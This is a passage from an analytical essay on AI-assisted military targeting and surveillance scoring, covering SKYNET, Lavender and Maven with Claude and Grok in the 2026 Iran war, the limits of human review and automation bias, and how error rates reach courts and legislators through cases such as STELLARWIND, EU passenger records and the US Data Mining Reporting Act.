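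This is the critics' main objection, and the strike at Datta Khel in North Waziristan is their best-known example. On 17 March 2011, drones fired on a large open-air meeting and killed about 40 people. An unnamed US official said the men were heavily armed and had acted like militants. Survivors and Pakistani officials said the meeting was a jirga, a council of elders, held to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. A few Taliban were there too, apparently because nobody could settle such a dispute in the area without them. In both accounts, the drone operators could have seen much the same thing, a crowd of men, some of them linked to the Taliban, sitting together for a long time.

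Critics also object that some strikes took place where there was no war. *Lethal sterility* sets out their argument that killing a suspect away from a recognised battlefield, without first trying to detain him, violates human rights law. Defenders reply that al-Qaeda chose to operate from places where no police force could reach it. That is a serious argument about parts of Waziristan in 2010, but it does not apply to the eastern Pacific, where the Coast Guard continues to stop boats and arrest their crews.

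### Could a learned score meet the test?

The law of armed conflict does not forbid a commander to use a computer's output as evidence. If a vision model detected men firing a mortar, its output would be evidence of a hostile act, just as a lookout's report would be. If tests showed that the model was at least as reliable as the lookout, it would be odd to accept the lookout's report but reject the model's output.

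SKYNET's random forest instead scored phone users on behaviour such as taking incoming calls, changing SIM cards and travelling to Lahore. These are not hostile acts, even in combination, so a score could justify an attack only as evidence that the phone's user fights for an armed group. Defenders of a score-based strike could reasonably reply that soldiers rely on indirect evidence all the time. They can attack a sleeping commander whom nobody has seen do anything hostile, if other intelligence shows that he is a commander.

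The random forest was trained to recognise couriers, but it isn't clear that an army may lawfully attack a courier. A man carrying orders for tomorrow's ambush is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, at least while he carries them. In the Red Cross's view, a man who takes bin Laden's letters to his relatives probably is not, though the United States might count him as a member of al-Qaeda. The model might give both men the same score, so even if it identified couriers perfectly, it would not settle which of them could lawfully be attacked.

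Lavender, as the officers described it, comes closer to the legal question of who may be attacked because it rates how likely someone is to belong to an armed group. But not all members of Hamas fight, since it also ran Gaza's government. If the army counted civil defence workers as members when it trained the model, a high rating could correctly predict that someone fits the army's label, even though fitting it doesn't make a person a lawful target.

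Civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection from attack only while they do so. A score calculated from months of phone records describes a person's habits but does not show what that person is doing at a given moment. It could therefore support an attack at any hour only if it established that fighting was the person's continuing role.

The law also presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. At the 1.1% precision estimated for SKYNET's better random forest, a flag would leave far too much doubt. Lavender's reported 90% is harder to judge, because the law sets no number. Of every ten people attacked because of such a rating, one would on average be a civilian whom the army had deliberately targeted. Because he was the target, he would not count as collateral damage, the term for bystanders who die in an attack on someone else, and the army could not excuse his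 death by weighing it against the military value of attacking the other nine. It would have to argue that it had reasonably concluded he was a fighter from what it knew about him specifically. The gatecrasher puzzle suggests why many people would find a rating alone unconvincing even if it were right 99% of the time.

The duty to verify makes it harder still to rely on a score alone. An agency that has time to collect months of phone records usually has time to identify the phone's user and watch what he does. A commander who knows only that a man scored 0.9 can't tell whether the score reflects meetings with a bomb-maker or a job driving lorries, so he can't decide what to check. If a drone sent to watch the man films him loading rockets into a truck, that would justify an attack whatever his score.

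## Human review of machine-generated suspicion

Governments answer most criticism of machine-generated targets by saying that a person decides what to attack. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, he added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions." The IDF gives much the same answer about Lavender.

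These statements concern the last step before an attack. They would be true of an officer who approved a thousand names without reading one. To answer the criticism, the officer has to be able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one and act on the difference, which takes four things:

- independent information, meaning evidence about the target that the model did not use
- enough time to look at that evidence
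- authority to refuse, without having to prove the machine wrong
- feedback, so that reviewers find out which of their past approvals were mistakes

An officer who lacks time, independent evidence or the authority to reject a name can still sign the order. SKYNET's analysts, the "human in the loop" of the NSA slides, may have had plenty of time, but they checked metadata mostly against more metadata. Formal authority may also have little effect in practice. If an officer can accept a name with one click but must write a page to reject it, he will probably accept the doubtful ones.

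US rules leave most of this open. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes Pentagon policy as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What this requires in practice depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

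### Five hours or five hundred

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people a day. One reviewer could check them all in about five and a half hours by spending 20 seconds on each, the time one officer reported for Lavender. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 500 hours and require 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

Militaries often buy such software to avoid employing those 63 people. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, with a team of twenty. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that this team performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. If all twenty did nothing but review flags for eight hours a day, they could spend just under ten minutes on each of the 1,000 flags. Most of the two thousand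 support staff presumably never reviewed a target, but some might have noticed a mistake.

To spend half an hour on each flag, the twenty reviewers would have to raise the threshold until the system flagged only 320 people a day, so they would miss more real targets.

### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. Agreeing with a machine is therefore not a bias in itself, since ignoring one that is nearly always right would be foolish. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust.

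Deferring to automated systems and wrongly overruling them have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

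People can become worse at reviewing a model's output when the model is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The same could easily happen with lists of suspects. An analyst would soon learn to doubt every flag from SKYNET's better forest, which had an estimated precision of 1.1%. If Lavender's precision is 90%, as reported, an officer who approves every flag is right nine times out of ten and gets little practice in spotting errors.

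### Experiments with aircraft

In a study published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to decide.

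In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after their first answer and could then switch answers. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly made the recommendation right or wrong.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after receiving its advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

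The 20%, 25% and 16% figures show how often participants switched, whether the advice was good or bad, so they measure influence more than error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For this analysis they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the visible features.

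| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is about twice the second because it leaves out the rounds with good advice. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. This is the study's best evidence that human review can work, since bad advice usually did not change the cadets' answers.

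Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the count of rejections appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it nine times out of ten. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 1,592, so it can hardly have excluded the rounds in which the person and the machine agreed.

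The groups are also hard to compare, because practice scores averaged 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training made the difference.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting the description. An analyst who hears that a model has a false alarm rate of 0.008% is in a similar position if the figure comes from a test on seven couriers.

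### Why real review is harder

The experiments probably overstate how well human review works in practice. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an officer who opens a flagged man's file already knows the machine's result. Participants in the easier rounds could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, but nobody can tell from a phone's travel record whether its owner is a courier.

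An agency could make blind review, described earlier as a way to test a model, part of its daily routine by showing analysts the score only after they have recorded their own judgment. This fits a 2025 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, which found that the most effective designs prompted people to verify the output independently. Explanations of the machine's reasoning could backfire if they were too simple or too demanding.

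Feedback is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because strikes often destroy the evidence of a mistake and the military may not even know whether AI helped to choose the target. But an agency can test its reviewers without waiting for a strike. If it hides 20 files it knows to be wrong among 1,000 real ones and the officers approve 18 of the 20, the review is catching one mistake in ten. Neither the Pentagon nor the IDF appears to have published such a figure.

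Some failures of review come from policy and have little to do with psychology. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of officers approving Lavender's suggestions in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine also described a policy when they said the army did not require them to check why Lavender had picked someone. Training against automation bias won't help an officer ordered to trust the list, whichever account of the timing is right.

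### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of human review in the US military. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The system had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024.

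Commanders could ask the combined system for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or communications nodes, ranked by strategic importance. Maven could also propose which unit should attack and with what weapons. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Accounts of Claude's role differ slightly. Lyngaas cites multiple sources familiar with the operations who said that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. A source told The Independent that Claude helped staff understand large numbers of intelligence reports and that humans were responsible for choosing targets. Both accounts can be true, because a tool can put a site on a list that an officer then approves. Claude was not the only model involved. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026)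 reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, in a sworn declaration in June, credited a government version of xAI's Grok with contributing to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Changing models makes feedback harder to use, since what a reviewer has learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to Grok's.

US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. When a Council on Foreign Relations panel asked what was new about this war, Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, answered "scale."

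These numbers do not prove that anyone skimped on checking. Spending half an hour on each target, at an average of 342 targets a day, would take about 171 hours a day, which 22 people could cover. Even the first day's 1,000 targets would need only the 63 people in the earlier example, and analysts may have prepared many of those files before the war. A command the size of Cooper's could find the staff, but there is no public record of how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

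Official descriptions of Maven's speed are hard to interpret. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Cooper's region had fallen from weeks to hours. An officer may still have an hour to think about the result if the seconds refer to searching data, but has no time to think if they cover everything from detection to approval.

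### Were any of the targets people?

Most of the published information concerns sites and equipment. The White House's count included more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets. Independent information is much easier to get about a site than about a suspected courier, because an officer who doubts that a site is a radar station can ask for a recent picture of it.

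There are some signs that the military has used such software against individuals. Klare includes "senior commander" among the kinds of target Maven could list. The military used Maven in the al-Baghdadi raid, and Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In both operations, the US government already knew whom it was looking for. The published accounts do not say whether the software helped to identify anyone.

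Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, went further on Democracy Now!, saying that AI systems look for suspicious patterns in who meets and talks with whom, and then nominate targets. Such systems would be very similar to SKYNET, but Jones was describing US and Israeli systems together and gave no example from Iran. Stanley confirmed in his statement that his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence to Maven. Maven may well have had data suitable for rating people, but no public report shows that Maven or Claude scored individual Iranians for their resemblance to known militants.

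### Software as a second pair of eyes

Stanley argues that the software strengthens human judgment. He told the subcommittee that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and staff had to switch between eight disconnected screens. A tired person comparing eight screens will miss things, and an officer who sees all the evidence in one place may notice that two sources disagree.

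Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still help if they use it in addition to their own search, but it does harm if it replaces that search. In an early test of Maven, according to Just Security, the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow. If the overall rates are the shares of tanks that each would find, and their errors are independent, analysts who watched all the footage and also used the software would miss about 6% of tanks, compared with 16% without it. Analysts who looked only at what the software had flagged would find about half of the tanks.

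Software could also detect outdated data by comparing the label on a map with recent images, or by warning that nobody has checked a file for years. In Minab, US intelligence maps reportedly did not show that part of a former military base had become a school. A software warning could have mattered there, although commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike.

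If three layers of a combined display draw on the same old database entry, they will match, but the officer will have no additional independent information.

Some in the military also doubt that careful review of each target is possible in a major war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. That is a good reason to let software help target ships and missile launchers, but a much weaker reason to rush the review of suspects identified from months of phone records.

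### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. A central question was whether targeting has outpaced human checking. The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that investigates human rights issues but cannot pass laws.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance said that an approval button does not demonstrate control by itself. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed the time and information that reviewers need and whether anyone can audit their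 decisions afterwards. These points are close to the four conditions above. However, all five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes or universities, and nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir testified, so the hearing could not establish how long officers had spent on each target in Iran.

Several bills before Congress in 2026 would write human control into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators, a standard Maven would have failed in its early tank test. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on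 How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

None of the Senate proposals that Just Security examined defines how much time, information or independence a reviewer must have. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress to guarantee "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but does not specify how much of either is enough.

A bipartisan bill that Axios reported on in July comes closest to requiring independent information. For its first five years, it would require commanders to verify every AI-generated target with a non-AI source. That would be a safeguard when the target is a building, because someone would have to look at it, but for a suspected courier, an analyst could satisfy the rule by reading the same travel records that the model had used.

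## How error rates reach overseers

Officers who review a machine's suggestions can open the file, but overseers, such as inspectors general, courts and legislative committees, usually get a summary of another summary. The writer of either summary can leave out the error rate without trying to hide it.

### From a score to the word "probable"

SKYNET's best test result, dated June 2012, was a false-positive rate of 0.008% at a miss rate of 50%, measured on seven couriers and 100,000 random phones. The false-positive rate means little without the other details, and even the team's own summary slide mixed results from two different random forests.

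An analyst then has to put the result into words. US intelligence analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires them to describe the quality of their sources and methods and to explain their uncertainty. Since a revision in 2015, the directive has also tied certain phrases to ranges of probability.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
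| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst can't use this table to put a score into words until someone has worked out what share of the phones with that score belong to couriers. An analyst who sees a score of 0.9 may write "very likely", because 0.9 looks like 90%. If the better forest's precision is 1.1%, the directive's phrase for a flag without other evidence is "almost no chance".

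A single phrase can also combine several uncertain judgments. Suppose an analyst writes that a phone probably belongs to a man and that its user is probably a courier. If each "probably" means 55% to 80% and the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are true is between 30% and 64%. At the lower end, it would be "unlikely", in the directive's terms, that the man is the courier who uses the phone. The SKYNET slide on Ahmad Zaidan had "PROB" before his name, but apparently no such qualifier before "member of al-Qaeda".

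The directive treats confidence separately from probability. Analysts can have low confidence in a judgment that something is very likely if the evidence is thin, as it is in a test on seven couriers. They must not state a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. These rules are sensible, but they apply to written analysis, and a list of phone numbers sent to a strike cell may not include any.

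### Unstated thresholds and merged sources

A commander who hears that a model has "a false alarm rate of 0.008%" needs to know the threshold at which the team measured it. In the invented test described earlier, catching a fifth courier would have raised the false-positive rate from 0.18% to 0.9%. If a unit under pressure for more names lowered its threshold that far, it would produce about 495,000 false alarms in Pakistan instead of 99,000. The old test report would still be accurate for the earlier threshold, but not for the one the unit was using.

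The model's error rate is hardest to work out once an analyst has merged the model's flag with other sources. If a report concludes from a flag, an informant's tip and an intercepted call that a man is "likely" to be a courier, a reader can't tell how much the flag contributed. If he turns out not to be a courier, nobody will know whether to count the error against the model or the informant.

Decision-makers have reason to like merged reports. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied how British analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior officials. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study, which was done for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It drew on seven months of research across intelligence agencies and other government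 departments, according to Tsolova (2024), in *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*.

According to the study's findings, as quoted in Digital Watch's *The Alan Turing Institute stresses AI’s vital role in UK national security*, officials were more willing to trust intelligence involving AI when an interpretable source that did not involve AI corroborated it. This is sensible if the second source is independent. But officials' technical knowledge "varied greatly", so some would probably not know to ask whether the source was independent, or what the model's error rate was before corroboration. The study recommended that the official responsible for standards of intelligence assessment in Britain write guidance on communicating this kind of uncertainty.

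Software may eventually report its own uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from a US national laboratory, considers how tools built on large AI models should express uncertainty to analysts. This would help with the first step, from model to analyst, but someone would still have to pass the estimate on through the later steps to overseers.

### One tip in 83

Error rates do occasionally reach overseers. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' communications without warrants and their call and email records in bulk, in a program codenamed STELLARWIND. The NSA passed leads, called tippers, to the FBI, whose agents had to investigate them. As far as is known, the NSA found many of these leads by contact chaining from suspects' numbers rather than with a classifier.

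In 2004, the FBI general counsel's office sampled the tips to see how many had made a "significant contribution". A tip qualified if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist, or develop an informant who might know about terrorists. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, only 1.2% of the tips from 2001 to 2004 qualified. (GantNews gives the period as 2001 to 2005, which is hard to reconcile with a sample taken in 2004.) Two years later, the same office reviewed every tip from the program's wiretapping component between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful to the FBI's counterterrorism work.

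The 1.2% is a yield, which differs from precision. A tip that correctly pointed to a terrorist's accomplice would not have counted as a success if the FBI already knew about him, but the deportation of a suspected terrorist counted whether or not the suspicion was right. Still, most of the failures were probably dead ends. According to Lincoln Daily News (2009), a public summary of the inspectors general's findings acknowledged that most leads had no connection to terrorism.

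Truthdig's *Bush's Wiretaps Now Even More Warrantless* quotes a passage in which many FBI witnesses still considered the leads worth pursuing because of the "mere possibility" that they would produce something useful. If each tip took an agent ten hours, finding a useful one took about 830 hours, which could be a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a terrorist. However, a "mere possibility" would justify the program at any yield, including the zero in the second review. A proper argument would have to estimate the value of a useful tip and the harm the other 82 did to the people under investigation.

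The figure took years to reach anyone outside the executive branch who could make that comparison. Congress ordered a review in 2008, and in July 2009 the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence delivered their report (Inspectors General, 2009) to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses. The public learned of the 1.2% figure in April 2015, about eleven years after the FBI's lawyers did, when the Obama administration released a redacted version of the full report because The New York Times had sued for it.

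Secrecy affected people inside the government too. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, had been approving the program for two and a half years before he learned, in March 2004, exactly what it involved beyond wiretapping. Until then, he could hardly have asked what those other activities yielded. The inspectors general concluded that the secrecy had made the program less effective, and that many intelligence officials later struggled to name an attack it had stopped, according to Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015).

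### Wrong matches in European passenger records

The European Union has published much better figures for a system that checks air passengers. Under a 2016 law, the PNR Directive, airlines send the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", or rules about suspicious travel. National authorities told the European Commission (2020) that a passenger might attract attention, for example, by choosing a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or by taking luggage that does not suit the length of the trip. Staff must review each match by hand before passing anyone's details to the police or another authority.

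| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged automatically | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after manual review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flagged passengers dropped at review | 84% | 81% |

The first two rows are the Commission's figures, and the third is calculated from them. The Commission used the 2019 figures to argue that the system delivered "targeted results" and left the vast majority of travellers alone. In June 2022, the EU's highest court ruled in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case that a Belgian human rights group had brought against the system. Citing the same statistics, the court said that at least five out of six people the system identified were incorrect matches (CJEU, 2022).

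Both descriptions come from the same counts. Fewer than one passenger in 200 was flagged in error, and more than four flags in five were errors. A reader who saw only the Commission's version would think the system very accurate, and one who saw only the Court's would think it hopeless. (The Court's wording is also slightly too strong. Five in six is 83.3%, which fits 2018 but not 2019, and rounding in the published percentages can't account for the gap.)

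A low percentage can also represent a large number of people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021) applied the 2019 rates to the 924 million passengers on intra-EU and extra-EU routes in 2018. That gave about 5.45 million people flagged, of whom staff would have dropped 4.44 million and passed on 1.02 million. These figures are illustrative, because the passenger total may include flights whose records nobody collected, and it counts someone who flies ten times a year ten times.

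Overseers can't see from the published figures what happened to the people passed on, or which kind of check went wrong. The Commission counts a match as confirmed once a member of staff has approved it, so the 0.11% may include many people whom the police then found to be innocent. The EDPB points out that booking records often lack a date of birth, so a traveller can match a wanted man just by sharing his name. That is a mistake about identity, like the one in Takhar. Flagging a passenger who fits a rule about expensive routes is a different problem, much closer to SKYNET's, and one combined rate can't show how often the rules themselves are wrong.

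The Court did not strike the system down. It accepted that false positives limited the system's usefulness, but noted that automated checks had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. It held that whether the system was appropriate "essentially depends" on the manual review working properly. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal website, criticises the judges for never saying how many false positives would be too many, and for ignoring the base-rate problem of searching hundreds of millions of passengers for a few offenders.

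The EDPB had already questioned whether the benefits were proven. The Commission relied on thirteen case studies, including one about a fugitive arrested as he landed from outside the EU. The board pointed out that border guards would have checked him against the wanted list anyway, so the passenger record only gave the police more time to prepare.

### What the Court required of the machine

The judges put more weight on procedure than on numbers. Passenger Information Units must review their criteria regularly and use experience to reduce false positives. The criteria must take account of circumstances that count for a passenger as well as against. Staff need clear, objective standards for reviewing matches, and they may not pass on a match that gives them no reasonable suspicion. The units must also document all this processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether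 it was lawful.

Overseers can use documentation only if they have access to it. In its 2020 survey, the Commission found that one member state did not guarantee its data protection officer access to all the unit's data. Another had not required the unit to make its logs available to the national supervisory authority, and two more had written that requirement into law incorrectly.

The Court was strictest about machine learning. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the law says that criteria must be "pre-determined". It also reasoned that staff might be unable to understand why an opaque program had flagged someone, which would make their review pointless, and that the passenger might then be unable to challenge the result in court.

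It is unclear how much this prohibits. Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article calls the passage "rather ambiguous" and reads it as perhaps allowing machine learning to set the criteria under very strict conditions. A random forest like SKYNET's doesn't change its rules after training, so a unit could argue that it is pre-determined within the letter of the judgment. The Court's concern about opacity would still apply, because a reviewer can't easily say why several hundred decision trees together flagged a passenger.

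The judgment governs only passenger records. The Court also held that member states may use those records only for the purposes listed in the directive, and indicated that general monitoring by intelligence services is not one of them. Therefore, none of these requirements binds an intelligence agency that trains a model on its own intercepts.

### The Data Mining Reporting Act

Since 2007, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act has required every U.S. federal agency that uses or develops data mining to report to Congress and update the report at least once a year. The report must describe the technology, the data sources and the agency's basis for deciding that a pattern indicates terrorism or crime. It must also assess the program's effect on privacy and its "efficacy or likely efficacy" in providing accurate information that serves the program's goals.

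The last of these comes closest to a duty to report error rates, but the Act does not require a number. An agency could plausibly comply by writing that a program "has proved valuable to analysts", without giving a false-positive rate or a yield, or saying who ran the test.

The definition of data mining leaves out even more. It covers pattern-based searches for signs of terrorist or criminal activity. It excludes searches that are "subject-based", or that retrieve information by using a specific person's identifiers or other inputs associated with a specific individual or group. Information that anyone can get without paying does not count as a database. On a plain reading, this is how the Act would apply to the methods described so far:

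| Search | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Finding every phone that went from Peshawar to Lahore and back | Probably |
| Scoring 55 million phones with a random forest | Probably, but open to dispute |
| Contact chaining from a suspect's number | No |
| Locating a known suspect's phone | No |
| Looking for suspicious patterns in free public posts | No |

The Act doesn't settle whether the random forest counts as a pattern search. The NSA trained it on the phones of seven known couriers, and a government lawyer could call those phones "inputs associated with" specific people. The better reading is that the forest did search for a pattern, since nobody used a courier's number to pull up a stranger's record.

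Because the Act excludes contact chaining, it would not have required a report on a program that only traced suspects' contacts, however low its yield. This exclusion affected the 2009 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to Nextgov's *Advocacy group urges a broader view of data mining* (2010), that report omitted many of the office's counterterrorism efforts that used link-analysis tools, along with any assessment of whether those tools worked.

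Agencies put classified information in an annex that the public can't see. The Act lists the committees that may receive the annex, including those on intelligence, homeland security, the judiciary and banking. It does not list the armed services committees, which oversee the Pentagon. If the military reported on a model that rated suspects, the Act itself would not entitle the lawmakers most responsible for overseeing air strikes to read the annex.

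CyberScoop points out that the Act also has no means of enforcement, so nothing happens to an agency that reports late, vaguely or not at all. It adds that agencies don't have to report publicly if they report to Congress confidentially. The text of the Act exempts only the annex, but without enforcement, an agency can avoid publishing anything by putting everything in the annex. The privacy group EPIC (2025) wants Congress to rewrite the definition, set expectations for adequate reports, and make agencies tell the public whenever they submit a confidential one.

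### How a counting rule can erase mistakes

An agency can report honestly and still mislead if it has no category for recording a mistake. In May 2012, for example, the New York Times, citing several administration officials, reported that the Obama administration counted military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless they were later cleared.

Suppose a strike kills ten people: the target, five other men, a woman and three children. The target was a farmer whom an analyst had mistaken for a courier, and two of the other men were militants. The strike killed eight civilians, but under the reported rule the official civilian count would be four. The farmer would be recorded as a militant, so the strike would look like a success for the method that identified him.

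Under such a rule, the recorded rate of mistaken identity depends mostly on how thoroughly anyone investigates afterwards. If 10% of targets are misidentified, and investigators later clear one in 20 of those men, the recorded rate will be 0.5%, and it will fall to zero if they stop investigating.

In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the government's first totals for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It counted 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and estimated that they had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. That would make non-combatants 2% to 5% of the dead. The office acknowledged in the same release that outside organisations' estimates ranged from just over 200 non-combatant deaths to more than 900.

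In the release, the government also denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant. This contradicts the usual version of the 2012 account, though the administration may have changed its practice since then, or the officials in that account may have been describing a rule's effect rather than its wording. The government did not break down its totals by strike, country or year, so outsiders could not check how it had counted the men who died in a disputed case such as the meeting at Datta Khel.

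An executive order issued the same day required new totals every year. President Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who worked in the Biden White House, argues that national security AI sits inside two black boxes. The inner one is the model, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. The outer one is official secrecy, which keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from learning how agencies use the model. Each makes the other worse, because legislators with security clearances may not know what to ask about the model, and the computer scientists who would know usually have no clearance.

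This account explains well why overseers struggle to judge whether a particular decision was reasonable, but it applies less well to error rates. An overseer can measure how often a model is wrong without understanding how it works, just as a doctor can learn how often a test gives false positives without knowing its chemistry. SKYNET's slides are hard to evaluate because the test was small and the labels were doubtful, and a perfectly transparent model would have had the same problems. Error rates are hard for overseers to assess mostly because of the outer box and the lack of reliable ground truth.

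Agencies have serious reasons to keep the details of these programs secret. A courier who learned that SIM swaps raised his score would stop swapping, and one who knew the threshold could work out how much he could travel without being flagged. Even the miss rate alone could help al-Qaeda, which might send two couriers with the same message if it learned that half escape notice. Publishing the data sources could also expose a phone company or foreign government that had cooperated.

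But these are mostly reasons to withhold features, thresholds and sources from the public. They are weak reasons to withhold an error rate from a cleared committee, which already receives more sensitive secrets, and even weaker reasons to withhold old yields. It is hard to see how publishing the 1.2% yield in 2009 would have helped a terrorist, and the EU's passenger system kept running after the Commission published its rates.

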